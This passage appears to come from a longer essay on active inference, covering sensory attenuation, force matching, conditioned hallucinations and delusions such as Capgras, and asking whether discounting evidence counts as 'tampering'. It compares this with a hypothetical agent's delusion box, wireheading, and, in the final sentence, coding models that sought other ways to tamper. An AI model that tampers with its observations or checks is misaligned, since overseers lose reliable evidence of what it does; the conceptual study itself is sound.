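Suppose the thermometer's errors are usually about 1 degree, and the agent lowers π from 1 to 0.01 to accommodate a single reading that is 10 degrees off. This reduces the surprise of that reading by 47.2 nats but raises the surprise of each ordinary reading by 1.81 nats. After 27 ordinary readings, the agent's total surprise is higher than if it had left π at 1.

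This safeguard works only if the agent learns its precisions from its record of errors. If it is certain from the start that the thermometer is useless, it will keep incurring 4.61 nats instead of 2.80 and never correct itself. The agent would have more incentive to exploit a different fault, the ability to choose a new precision after seeing each reading. It would then incur 2.80 nats for the bad reading and only 0.5 for an ordinary one, and nothing would discourage it from dismissing every error as noise.

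### Why an agent has to discount its senses in order to move

In active inference, the brain moves the body by predicting the sensations a movement would produce, rather than by sending commands to the muscles. Reflexes in the spinal cord then move the limb until those sensations arrive. But someone about to raise an arm predicts the feeling of a rising arm while sensory evidence correctly indicates that the arm is still. If that evidence outweighs the prediction, the brain corrects the prediction and the arm stays still. *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* (Brown, Adams and colleagues, 2013) argues that the brain must briefly reduce the precision of this evidence to move at all.

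Brown and colleagues simulated an agent that could press on itself. It felt its own force through both touch and proprioception (the sense of the body's position and effort), but felt outside forces through touch alone. A parameter γ controlled how far sensory precision fell as the agent's own force rose. The agent had a prior belief that it was about to press. With γ at 6, it pressed as predicted. With γ at 2, the sensory evidence outweighed the prior belief, and the agent confidently concluded that nothing was happening and barely moved. Brown and colleagues compare this to athletes who choke under pressure because they pay too much attention to movements they have practised for years.

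While the agent moves, its estimate of its own force becomes less certain. It should also be worse at detecting touches from outside, because the whole channel is affected. Brown and colleagues cite experiments in which people did detect such touches less well during voluntary movement. Similarly, people do not see the world sweep past each time they move their eyes, which *Reframing the lived experience of persistent dizziness* (2026) gives as an example of attenuation.

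The agent discounts a true report that its arm is still, but this is almost the reverse of tampering, because the arm then moves and the mismatch disappears. Someone carrying in firewood similarly disregards a thermometer reading that the fire will soon change. The coin-toss agent also disregarded its evidence, but it did not act to make the world match its prediction.

### Force matching

Most people cannot tickle themselves, and a touch generally feels weaker when they produce it. Shergill, Bays and colleagues measured this effect in *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003). They first had six pairs of people take turns pressing on each other's left index finger. A motor started each exchange with a force of 0.25 newtons, and the researchers told each person to return the same force they had just felt. Neither knew what the other had been told. The force rose by an average of 38 per cent on every turn,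 for a total increase of 3.2 newtons over eight turns, which suggests that when two people each say the other hit harder, both may be reporting honestly.

To find the cause, the researchers tested another 12 people alone. The motor pressed on the left index finger, and the participant then tried to reproduce the force. People consistently pressed too hard when they pressed on the finger with their other hand, but were much more accurate when they used a joystick that controlled the motor. Compared with the joystick, pressing directly added 0.53 newtons at the low end and made the applied force rise 49 per cent faster as the target increased. Shergill and colleagues conclude that a force feels about half as strong when people generate it themselves.

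Patients with schizophrenia show less of this effect. Shergill's group later compared 19 patients with 19 healthy volunteers on the same task. The excess over the target made up 43.5 per cent of the force the healthy volunteers applied but only 27.5 per cent of the force the patients applied, so the patients were more accurate. The two groups did equally well with the joystick, so a general difference in motor skill does not explain the patients' advantage. However, nearly all the patients were taking antipsychotic drugs, which makes it harder to tell what the illness itself contributes.

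Tests on healthy people avoid that problem. In *Deficits in sensory prediction are related to delusional ideation in healthy individuals*, Teufel, Kingdon and colleagues (2010) gave the task to 28 healthy people and found that those with more delusion-like ideas overshot less (a correlation of −0.42). Overshoot was not significantly correlated with scores on a second questionnaire about such ideas, and it had almost no correlation (0.01) with scores on a questionnaire about odd perceptual experiences. Weak attenuation therefore does not seem to go with unusual perception in general.

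### Whether lower precision explains the effect

Brown and colleagues reproduced the force-matching results with their simulated agent, but only with an extra assumption. Lowering sensory precision made the agent less certain of its own force but barely lowered its best estimate. To explain why the force would feel weaker, they assumed that people report the lower end of a 90 per cent confidence interval, as if answering "it was at least this strong". They acknowledge that little research has directly tested whether uncertainty makes a stimulus feel weaker.

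Shergill and colleagues favour an older explanation, in which the brain uses a copy of the motor command to predict the touch and removes part of the predicted sensation. *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability* (2025) develops a version in which the brain divides the signal by a noisy prediction instead of subtracting it. Shergill and colleagues doubt that attention is responsible, because the task was to judge the force accurately, whereas Brown and colleagues treat attenuation as a withdrawal of attention.

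There is evidence both for and against explaining attenuation as a general drop in precision. People also feel outside touches less strongly while they move, and even up to 400 milliseconds before, when no copy of a motor command could have predicted the touch. Brown and colleagues take this as evidence for such a drop. But *The positive dimension of schizotypy is associated with a reduced attenuation* (Asimakidou, Job and Kilteni, 2022) reports that, among 100 healthy people, those with more traits resembling the positive symptoms of schizophrenia, such as unusual beliefs and perceptions, had both weaker attenuation and less precise perception of their own touch. If attenuation were simply a loss of precision, people with weaker attenuation should be better at telling their own touches apart.

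The two explanations differ in whether the agent loses information. An agent that subtracts the predicted effect of its own action loses none if the prediction is right, just as an agent that knows its heating pad adds ten degrees can subtract them from the thermometer reading. Lowering the precision of the whole channel does lose information, but only while the movement lasts.

An agent that fully trusts its senses can also form false beliefs. Brown and colleagues simulated the patients' results by reducing attenuation and making the agent's higher-level beliefs about 55 times as precise, so that it could still move. The agent then judged forces accurately, but whenever it pressed, it also inferred that something outside was pushing back, to explain a mismatch that a normal agent would have ignored. Brown and colleagues liken this false belief to a delusion.

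### Hallucination as a prior that outweighs the senses

On the strong-prior account of hallucination, a strong enough prior might make someone hear a voice in silence, just as it can turn a reading of 10 degrees into a belief of 19. According to *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* (2018), this could happen because the expectation of a voice is too precise, or because the brain gives too little weight to the silence that contradicts it.

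Only the ratio of the two precisions matters for the resulting belief, but the two routes have opposite effects on surprisal. An agent's uncertainty about a reading combines its uncertainty about the room with the sensor's noise, so the precision of its prediction is 1 / (1/π_prior + 1/π_sensor). When the agent expects 20 degrees and reads 10, this gives:

| | Prior precision | Sensor precision | Belief | Surprisal of the reading |
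| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced agent | 1 | 1 | 15 | 25.35 |
| Overconfident prior | 9 | 1 | 19 | 45.05 |
| Distrusted sensor | 1 | 1/9 | 19 | 6.15 |

An agent whose prior becomes overconfident keeps its belief but finds the sensor reading even less probable than before. Only distrusting the sensor lowers the surprisal. So if hallucinations come from overconfident priors, people who hallucinate are not avoiding surprise in the sense used here.

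### Conditioned hallucinations

Psychologists have been able to induce simple hallucinations since the 1940s by repeatedly pairing a sound with something visible and then leaving out the sound. Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017), in *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, used this method to test the strong-prior account. They recruited four groups, so that they could separate hearing voices from being ill:

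| | Hears voices | Does not hear voices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosed psychotic illness | 15 people | 14 people |
| No diagnosis | 15 people | 15 people |

The 15 people who heard voices daily without having a diagnosis gave their experiences a metaphysical explanation.

Participants listened for a faint tone in white noise while a checkerboard appeared on a screen. The researchers first measured how loud the tone had to be for each person to detect it. They then ran 12 blocks of 30 trials. In the early blocks, the checkerboard usually came with a tone at the person's threshold, so participants learned to expect one. Later blocks contained more and more trials with a fainter tone or none. When a participant reported a tone on a trial that had none, the researchers counted it as a conditioned hallucination.

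All four groups reported some hallucinated tones. The voice-hearers, with or without a diagnosis, reported significantly more than the others and were more confident about them. People whose hallucinations were more severe in daily life also had more in the laboratory. The groups differed only when there was no tone or the tone was so faint that people should have heard it just a quarter of the time. The precision formula predicts this pattern, because a prior has the most influence when the senses provide little evidence.

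Powers and colleagues then fitted a model of learning to each person's answers, with a parameter ν for the weight of the prior relative to the sensory evidence. This corresponds to the nine-to-one ratio in the thermometer example. Suppose that past trials lead someone to expect a tone with probability 0.8, but their ears detect nothing. The weighted average gives a tone a probability of 0.4 if ν is 1 and 0.6 if ν is 3, so someone with a ν of 3 is more likely than not to report a tone. Voice-hearers had significantly higher values of ν than the others, again regardless of diagnosis.

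Participants may have guessed "yes" without hearing anything, but Powers and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. Brain regions that respond to real tones were more active when people reported an absent tone than when they correctly reported silence. And in the model, the groups differed in how they perceived the trials but not in how noisily they turned perceptions into answers. The brain scans are the better evidence, because the second finding depends on the model correctly separating perception from decision. A standard analysis of the answers found that voice-hearers were more inclined to say "yes", but it cannot distinguish a false perception from a lenient decision. *Dynamic predictive templates in perception* offers some independent support. In its 2024 experiments, false alarms in a detection task had specific contents, which leaned more towards earlier experiences during periods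 when people relied less on their senses.

### Replications and failures

The main result has held up in larger samples. *Conditioned Hallucinations and Prior Overweighting Are State-Sensitive Markers of Hallucination Susceptibility* (2022) compared 249 people who hallucinated with 209 who did not. Conditioned hallucinations correlated more strongly with how often people had hallucinated recently than with more stable measures, such as how often they hallucinated at their worst. When 40 of the hallucinators took the test again, their rates of conditioned hallucination and their prior weights had changed along with their symptoms. The weight of the prior therefore seems to depend partly on a person's current state.

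*Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations* (Martin, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested 447 people online, with hypotheses registered in advance. People more prone to hallucination again reported hearing more tones that were not played and gave their priors more weight, but the effects were small, with standardized coefficients of 0.15 and 0.13. This may be partly because a sample drawn from the general public probably contains few people who hear voices every day.

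Martin and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a threatening cue would strengthen the effect, so they paired the tones with pictures of spiders for some participants and flowers for others. The spiders made no overall difference. Participants who feared spiders seemed to learn the link with the tone faster and drop it faster when it stopped holding, though the researchers offered this explanation only after seeing the data. In an earlier attempt, they had used a neutral cue to predict a picture of a spider, but this reversed design produced no conditioning, even in the control group.

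*Investigating the lateralisation of experimentally induced auditory verbal hallucinations* (2023) found the opposite of the usual result in an experiment with spoken words. After conditioning, people more prone to hallucination reported hearing fewer words that had not been played, though the statistical evidence for this was uncertain. The paper suggests that conditioning may have raised everyone's expectations so much that individual differences disappeared.

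Other researchers have questioned what a "strong prior" is. In *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech*, Batkovskyte, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to identify distorted words. Participants made their own guess before some words and were given one by the experimenter before others. Both kinds of guess were right half the time. People prone to hallucination were more influenced by their own guesses when these were wrong, and made less use of the experimenter's guesses when these were right. They may overestimate the precision of expectations that they produce themselves, since giving more weight to every expectation would not easily explain this pattern.

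*Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* (2025) tested a range of computational models and rejected those that represented a strong prior as slow learning. An initial expectation of hearing something does not explain patients' bias either, because normal learning would soon remove it in a task where signals stayed equally common, and patients' bias persists. These results count less against Powers and colleagues' version of the theory than against some others, because ν measures how far an expectation shapes what a person hears on a given trial, not how fast the person learns.

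There is also a tension with force matching, where the results suggest that predictions in schizophrenia are too weak.

### Whether down-weighting is tampering

In all these cases the inputs stay the same, so this could be tampering only in the wider sense, which covers how an agent weights its observations. Even then, an agent tampers only if it reduces a signal's weight in order to make its evidence look better.

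The hallucination experiments show that some people rely more on what they expect, but not that they do so because it lowers their surprisal. The parameter ν is a ratio, so it cannot distinguish an overconfident prior, which would raise surprisal, from distrust of the senses, which would lower it. Distrust could also be justified, because in a separate experiment with 92 people, Batkovskyte and colleagues found that those prone to hallucination were worse at telling distorted speech from similar sounds without words.

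Participants also had no reason to want a tone. A better test would make silence unwelcome, for example by having each tone signal a small payment, and measure whether people then gave silence less weight. It would also have to rule out that hoping for a tone had changed only their answers. Placebo pain relief comes closer to tampering, since the relief is welcome, but it doesn't show that the brain changes the pain signal *because* this lowers surprisal.

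In the simulations of movement, too, the researchers set γ, so the agent did not choose how much to attenuate. But in *Attenuating oneself*, Limanowski and Friston (2020) describe setting precision as a covert mental action and argue that every plan includes expectations about precision. On that view, an agent could in principle compare a plan to distrust its thermometer with a plan to light a fire.

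The appeal of distrusting a sensor, like that of editing beliefs directly, depends on which model the agent uses to score the plan. For the agent that knows its room is cold and prefers "warm" readings with probability 0.99, doing nothing has an expected free energy of 4.15. If the agent uses its present model to predict the effect of distrusting the thermometer, the score stays at 4.15, because the dial will still show "cold" nine times in ten. If it uses the model it would have afterwards, in which the thermometer is equally likely to show "warm" or "cold", the score improves to 2.31. Lighting the fire is still better, at 0.957. The agent would therefore choose distrust only if it had no wood and scored the plan with the model it would have afterwards.

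## Protecting a belief from the evidence: delusion

The agent in the cold room protects one belief by distrusting one instrument, its thermometer. People with delusions can hold a belief against nearly everything they see and hear. *Delusion* (Sullivan-Bissett, 2024) describes delusions as beliefs that people form on inadequate evidence and that resist contrary evidence. For example, someone may believe that an impostor has replaced his wife, or that the government is watching everything he does.

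If brains minimize surprise, a delusion could be the human version of tampering, in which the person reinterprets every observation until nothing counts against the belief. Researchers who explain delusions through prediction error describe something like this, but they trace it to a fault in how the brain weighs its signals. So even if a delusion lowers surprise, that may not be why it lasts.

### From a false alarm to a fixed belief

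In 1974 Brendan Maher proposed that people form delusions by reasoning normally about abnormal experiences. *Perceiving is believing* (Fletcher and Frith, 2009) suggests a mechanism. A prediction error means that the brain's model may need to change, so errors attract attention and start new learning. If the brain produces these errors when nothing unusual has happened, ordinary events seem to mean something. The paper quotes Norma MacDonald, who wrote that "the walk of a stranger on the street could be a 'sign'" that she had to interpret.

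Part of their evidence comes from an effect called blocking. If a light already predicts a reward, people who then see the light together with a new shape learn little about the shape, because the reward doesn't surprise them. In people with schizophrenia this effect is weaker, as if the expected reward still produced a prediction error. Brain scans also support this. In healthy volunteers, the midbrain responded more to meaningful events than to neutral ones, but in 14 people with early psychosis this difference was smaller or partly reversed.

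Persistent errors need an explanation. *The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis* (Adams, Stephan and colleagues, 2013) compares this to driving a car whose temperature warning light reacts to the slightest fluctuation. The garage finds nothing wrong, but the light keeps flashing, so the driver begins to suspect the garage, and then the guide that recommended it. His suspicions sound slightly paranoid to anyone who has not seen the warning light, but he is reasoning sensibly from a signal that he wrongly takes to be precise.

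A high-level belief that explains the errors also affects how the person interprets later events. *Delusional predictions and explanations* (Parrott, 2019) quotes a patient who thought that the whole nation was playing a game with him and that the President was about to visit. When the President didn't come, the patient decided the President had changed his mind.

### Capgras delusion in numbers

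People with Capgras delusion believe that an identical-looking impostor has replaced someone they know well. A familiar face normally triggers a small bodily response, called autonomic arousal, but not in people with this delusion. As Parrott explains, the brain probably predicts the response and registers an error when it is missing. That error is accurate. It can't be the whole cause of the delusion, because some people with frontal lobe damage also lack the response and have no delusion. On the philosopher Andy Clark's version of the theory, the difference may be that people with Capgras delusion treat the error as far more precise than it is.

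A small change in precision can be enough to produce a delusion. Parrott cites a model by Ryan McKay in which the patient's prior probability for the impostor hypothesis is only 0.00027. Suppose a woman normally feels 3 units of arousal on seeing her mother and would feel none on seeing a stranger, but today she sees her mother and feels none. If the noise is Gaussian with precision π, continuing to believe that this is her mother reduces accuracy by ½π × 3² = 4.5π nats. Switching to the impostor hypothesis adds −ln 0.00027 ≈ 8.2 nats of complexity.

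| Precision of the arousal signal | Cost of "my mother" | Cost of "an impostor" | Probability of an impostor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.5 | 8.2 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 0.69 |

When the precision doubles, the impostor becomes the better explanation. If the woman begins the next visit with a probability of 0.69 for the impostor, another missing response will hardly surprise her. Leaving out a constant, its surprisal falls from 7.8 nats to 0.4.

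But the belief should not last. Suppose the visitor tells a private family story. The real mother would do this with probability 0.9 and an impostor with probability 0.01, so the probability of an impostor drops back to 0.02. The delusion persists only if the woman assumes that any impostor would have studied the family. The story is then equally likely from either person, and the probability stays at 0.69. Under that assumption, a good memory, a familiar scar or the right handwriting would not lower the probability either.

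Other people's reassurance may fail for a similar reason. Sterzer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis*, suggest that faulty prediction makes other people seem unreliable, and that patients may trust their own information more than information from others. People prone to hallucination similarly favoured their own guesses in Batkovskyte and colleagues' experiment with distorted speech, but that experiment studied hearing words, not delusions.

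### Weak priors and strong priors

In this account, delusions begin because people respond too much to evidence. Sterzer and colleagues call it the canonical account of psychosis, in which prior beliefs are too imprecise compared with the senses. It would explain why people with psychosis are less susceptible to some visual illusions, which depend on prior expectations, and why they discount the feeling of their own touch less when asked to match a force. But hallucinations seem to come from priors that are too strong, as in the experiments with conditioned tones, and many people have both delusions and hallucinations.

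Delusions also become hard to change, which weak priors don't explain. *Prediction error, ketamine and psychosis*, by researchers who developed the prediction-error account, concedes that their own 2007 model explained how people update their beliefs too readily, and so failed to explain why the new beliefs then resist change.

Both tendencies show up in a task with coloured beads. The beads in an urn are 85 per cent one colour and 15 per cent another, and the participant has to work out which colour is the majority. Drawing one red bead makes a red majority 85 per cent likely, and a second raises that to 97 per cent. People with delusions typically decide after fewer beads than other people do. Adams and colleagues report that they are also more willing to change their answer in light of contrary evidence when they are free to do so. Yet Fletcher and Frith cite research in which deluded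 patients showed a bias against contrary evidence once a belief was strong enough.

Sterzer and colleagues try to resolve the conflict by pointing out that the brain makes predictions at many levels. Predictions about edges, sounds and movements could be weak while abstract beliefs about people and their intentions are strong, perhaps to compensate. In the car example, the warning light is oversensitive, and the driver's suspicion of the garage grows firm because it explains so many of the flashes. The balance may also change over time, since delusions are often malleable early in psychosis and fixed years later.

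Some evidence supports this. Sterzer and colleagues cite a study of ambiguous images in which people prone to hallucination relied more on prior knowledge of the overall scene and its details, while people prone to delusion relied less on knowledge of the details. In another study, delusion-prone people relied less on priors in perceptual decisions but not in cognitive ones. *Models of persecutory delusions* reports more mixed results. In one experiment, prior knowledge had more influence in people with worse symptoms, but priors that the experimenters had induced had less influence on patients than expected.

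A theory that allows weak and strong priors at different levels and times can fit almost any result, even opposite faults. In Clark's proposal, the brain overestimates the precision of its prediction errors. In Hohwy's, it expects too much noise, ignores correction and drifts into its own interpretation of events. Parrott considers this flexibility a strength because different delusions may have different causes. Sterzer and colleagues warn that a theory that explains everything would be of little use, and they call for experiments that measure low-level and high-level priors separately.

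### Spinning dots and fake glasses

Schmack and colleagues (2013) had already tried to find both kinds of prior in the same people, in *Delusions and the role of beliefs in perceptual inference*. Healthy volunteers filled in a questionnaire about delusion-like ideas, such as whether they ever felt there was a conspiracy against them. They then watched moving dots that looked like a rotating sphere. *Linking unfounded beliefs to genetic dopamine availability*, which used a similar method, describes a sphere of 450 dots that turned once every six seconds. The dots fit a rotation in either direction, so the direction the viewer sees can flip.

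In the first experiment, people with more delusion-like ideas saw the direction change more often. This suggests that their low-level prior is weak, because the expectation that things will keep moving as before normally holds the perceived direction steady.

In the second experiment, the researchers gave the volunteers glasses and told them the glasses would make the dots seem to turn mostly one way. The glasses did nothing, but during a learning phase the researchers made the dots really turn that way. When the researchers switched back to ambiguous dots, the volunteers still tended to see the direction they expected. The effect was stronger in people with more delusion-like ideas, as it should be if their high-level beliefs have more influence on what they see.

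A third experiment repeated this in a brain scanner. According to Live Science's *Delusional People See the World Through Their Mind's Eye*, the brain's response matched the direction people reported, and activity in the visual cortex was linked to activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in beliefs. These results make it less likely that the volunteers were saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

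The dots were ambiguous, so they didn't contradict the volunteers' belief about the glasses, although Live Science writes that the volunteers clung to it against the visual evidence. The volunteers also had good grounds for their belief, because the researchers had rigged the evidence in the learning phase. The experiment therefore shows that people can interpret an unclear observation to fit a belief, which is a weaker effect than keeping the belief despite clear evidence against it.

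Later results are mixed. *Perceptual instability in schizophrenia* compared 28 patients with 32 healthy people and found that the patients' perception of an ambiguous picture was less stable, especially in those with more delusional ideas. *No common factor for illusory percepts* found neither of Schmack and colleagues' two correlations. It measured stability differently, which may partly explain why it did not find the first correlation.

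### Card decks that keep changing

In *Paranoia as a deficit in non-social belief updating*, Reed, Uddenberg and colleagues (2020) tested whether paranoid people learn differently even when nobody threatens them. Participants repeatedly chose one of three decks of cards and either won 100 points or lost 50. At first, the decks' chances of winning were 90, 50 and 10 per cent. Whenever a participant had picked the best deck in nine of ten consecutive turns, the researchers secretly changed which deck was best. Halfway through, they also changed the chances to 80, 40 and 20 per cent, which made the decks harder to tell apart.

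A good player has to ignore an unlucky card but notice a real change. In the laboratory, 21 people low in paranoia reached an average of 4.8 of these changes, compared with 2.5 for 11 people high in paranoia. Reed and colleagues then tested 307 people online with four versions of the task. The more paranoid participants were more likely to switch decks after a win. In the version that matched the laboratory task, they switched after about 13 per cent of wins in the first half, compared with 4 per cent for the other participants.

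A model fitted to the choices suggested that paranoid participants expected the decks to change often and were quick to take an unlucky card as a sign of change. In the laboratory, only the less paranoid group significantly revised its expectation of change between the two halves. Rats given methamphetamine, which can cause paranoia in people, showed a similar pattern in a comparable task.

The modelling results are less secure than the sample size suggests. Online, they came mainly from the version that started easy and became harder, which only 16 highly paranoid people completed. More than half of the online participants also dropped out. But *Assumed shared belief about conspiracy theories in social networks protects paranoid individuals* reports the same links between paranoia and performance in a much larger sample of 831 people choosing between decks and 707 choosing between human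 collaborators. Participants' beliefs about the task did not depend on whether they were dealing with cards or people.

Expecting changes too often would be a poor way for paranoid people to protect themselves from surprise. Suppose the best deck changes on one turn in twenty. Someone who expects that rate has an average surprisal of 0.20 nats per turn about whether a change has occurred. Someone who expects a change on one turn in four averages 0.34 nats, because the extra surprise on all the turns without a change outweighs the reduced surprise when one occurs.

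### Why an impostor?

Parrott's main objection is that these theories explain why someone gives up a belief, but not why they adopt a particular new one. He imagines someone who always goes to Spain on holiday but goes to Greece this year because Spain has become too expensive. The price explains why this person did not go to Spain, but not why they chose Greece over Italy or staying at home. Similarly, a precise error might explain why a woman stops believing that the person in front of her is her mother, but not why she decides that the person is an impostor. She could instead suspect that her mother has changed her appearance or that her own brain is injured, or she could form no particular suspicion.

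The calculation for Capgras delusion has this gap. It started with a prior probability of 0.00027 for an impostor, and a different prior would have led to a different belief. Most people would never consider an impostor at all. A brain can't evaluate every possible hypothesis, so it has to select which ones to consider, and Parrott argues that this selection must go wrong in delusion.

Supporters of the theory have replied that a person's fears, knowledge and culture determine what the delusion is about. Parrott thinks this only restates what they need to explain. Supporters could also argue that the brain generates hypotheses by minimizing prediction error. He answers that this only postpones the problem, because the strange hypothesis must be among the options before the brain can select it.

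*Strange Beliefs*, a thesis on how delusions form, avoids the problem by making the idea of an impostor part of the experience itself. The patient perceives a loved one metaphorically as an impostor and then takes this perception literally, so the patient doesn't have to come up with the impostor as an explanation. But the thesis must then explain why the perception takes that form.

Two-factor theory is the main rival to the prediction-error account. As Panikratova, Abdullina and colleagues (2024) summarize it in *Aberrant Functional Connectivity Between Regions Involved in Belief Evaluation*, one impairment prompts the delusional idea and determines its content, while a second, the same in all delusions, stops the person from rejecting it. Researchers have linked the second impairment to an area of the right frontal lobe and insula. The need for both impairments explains why some people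 lack the bodily response to familiar faces but don't believe that impostors have replaced people they know, and why most people with a paralysed arm know that it is paralysed.

*Delusions and prediction error* replies that a second factor is necessary only if perception and inference are separate processes, and that the brain in fact infers the causes of its input at every stage. Fletcher and Frith accept that delusions after brain damage may require two deficits, but think it unlikely that two faults would coincide so regularly in schizophrenia. The theories still overlap, because a predictive-processing account can include two faults, as Parrott points out. Sterzer and colleagues acknowledge that weak priors and overly precise senses may be separate problems. Parrott's objection also applies to two-factor theory, because a missing bodily response does not by itself suggest an impostor.

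*Derationalizing Delusions* (2020) objects that both approaches look for faults in general reasoning, although delusions are overwhelmingly about other people. Nautilus' *Delusions Are Often Not So Delusional After All* describes an illustrative study of ten people, all of whom had persecutory delusions. Nine felt that everything around them carried special messages. Reed and colleagues show that the learning differences don't require a social threat, but an expectation that card decks will change does not explain why people believe that others are plotting against them.

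### Comparing delusion with the delusion box

Ring and Orseau's hypothetical agent programs a box to rewrite its observations before it receives them. In Capgras delusion, by contrast, the patient sees the face correctly, and the usual bodily response to a familiar face really is absent. When the brain does generate false prediction errors, they add surprise, so a surprise-minimizing agent would be very unlikely to program its box to produce them.

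Denial of paralysis is the closest match. After a stroke in the right half of the brain, some people insist that they can move their paralysed left arm, or even that they are moving it. Parrott describes an explanation in which the brain still predicts the movement, but no error arises when the arm stays still. The patient is left with the prediction, much as if a delusion box had supplied the expected sensations, but it was the stroke, not the patient, that removed the error.

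People sometimes explain this denial as self-protection, since it is painful to admit that an arm no longer works. Such a motive may contribute. It can't easily explain why the condition mostly affects the left side, because people with a paralysed right arm have the same reason to deny it. (Strokes that paralyse the right side often impair speech, so doctors may miss some cases.)

Whether a delusion lowers surprise depends on which observations one counts. In the Capgras example, believing in an impostor made the missing response much less surprising but raised the surprisal of the family story from 0.11 nats to 1.24. Assuming that the impostor had studied the family brought it back to 0.11. A delusion that is elaborate enough can therefore keep surprise low across many observations, although each new assumption may add complexity.

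Whether a delusion lowers surprise also depends on whether one measures surprise against what people forecast or what they prefer. A man who believes that his neighbours are plotting against him will not be surprised when they stop talking as he walks past. But hostility is far from what he prefers, so measured against his preferences, his surprise has gone up. Sullivan-Bissett notes that delusions can cause anxiety and impair people's lives. Fletcher and Frith contrast this with the experience of people who believe they can talk to the dead, who may get pleasure or pride from it and often know others who share their belief.

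This distress is strong evidence against comparing delusion with wireheading, since an agent that controlled its own reward would hardly choose to feel persecuted. It is weaker evidence against comparing delusion with the behavior of an agent like SMiRL, which is rewarded only for familiar observations and so would keep a room cold if it was used to the cold.

Avoidance resembles tampering in a different way, by keeping out evidence that could correct a belief. Suppose a man gives a probability of 0.5 to a plot against him, and thinks that if it is real, he has a 30 per cent chance of being attacked each time he goes out. Ten safe trips would reduce the probability of a plot to 0.03. If he stays at home for those ten days, he is also safe, but he expected that whether or not the plot was real, so the probability stays at 0.5. Clinicians call such precautions safety behaviours. Like hiding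 in the empty room, they are not tampering by the strict definition.

An active inference agent with the same belief would also stay at home. If its preferences assign probability 0.999 to not being attacked, a trip has an expected surprisal of 1.04 nats and provides 0.12 nats of information about the plot, while staying in has an expected surprisal of almost zero. The agent's incentive is to avoid an attack, and the belief survives as a side effect, even though the man might be delighted to learn that he was wrong.

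A few proposals come closer to saying that people keep a delusion because of what it does for them. Fletcher and Frith describe a speculative idea based on the finding that extra dopamine helps people learn from gains but not from losses. If the brain treats evidence for the delusion as a gain and evidence against it as a loss, an overactive dopamine system would make it learn only from the supporting evidence. This would be tampering in the wider sense if the brain did it to make its evidence look better. Sterzer and colleagues add that a delusion may give someone an identity, and that people can value a belief for its own sake. People would then keep the delusion because they value it, which need not have anything to do with surprise.

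*Everything is connected* treats a delusion as a mental habit. Choosing one hypothesis over another is a covert action, and like other actions it becomes more likely with repetition. The agent does choose the hypothesis, but the habit can continue long after it stops being useful.

Most delusions are better explained by a malfunction than by an incentive to tamper with evidence. Ketamine can produce delusion-like ideas, and methamphetamine can produce paranoia, without first giving anyone a new reason to want such beliefs. Adams and colleagues argue that the patient's inferences are the best possible ones given the precision that the patient's brain assigns to its signals. If that is right, correcting the precision should remove the support for a new delusion, although an old one may persist as a habit. An agent with an incentive to tamper would instead look for another way to do it, as Beigi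 and colleagues' coding models did.
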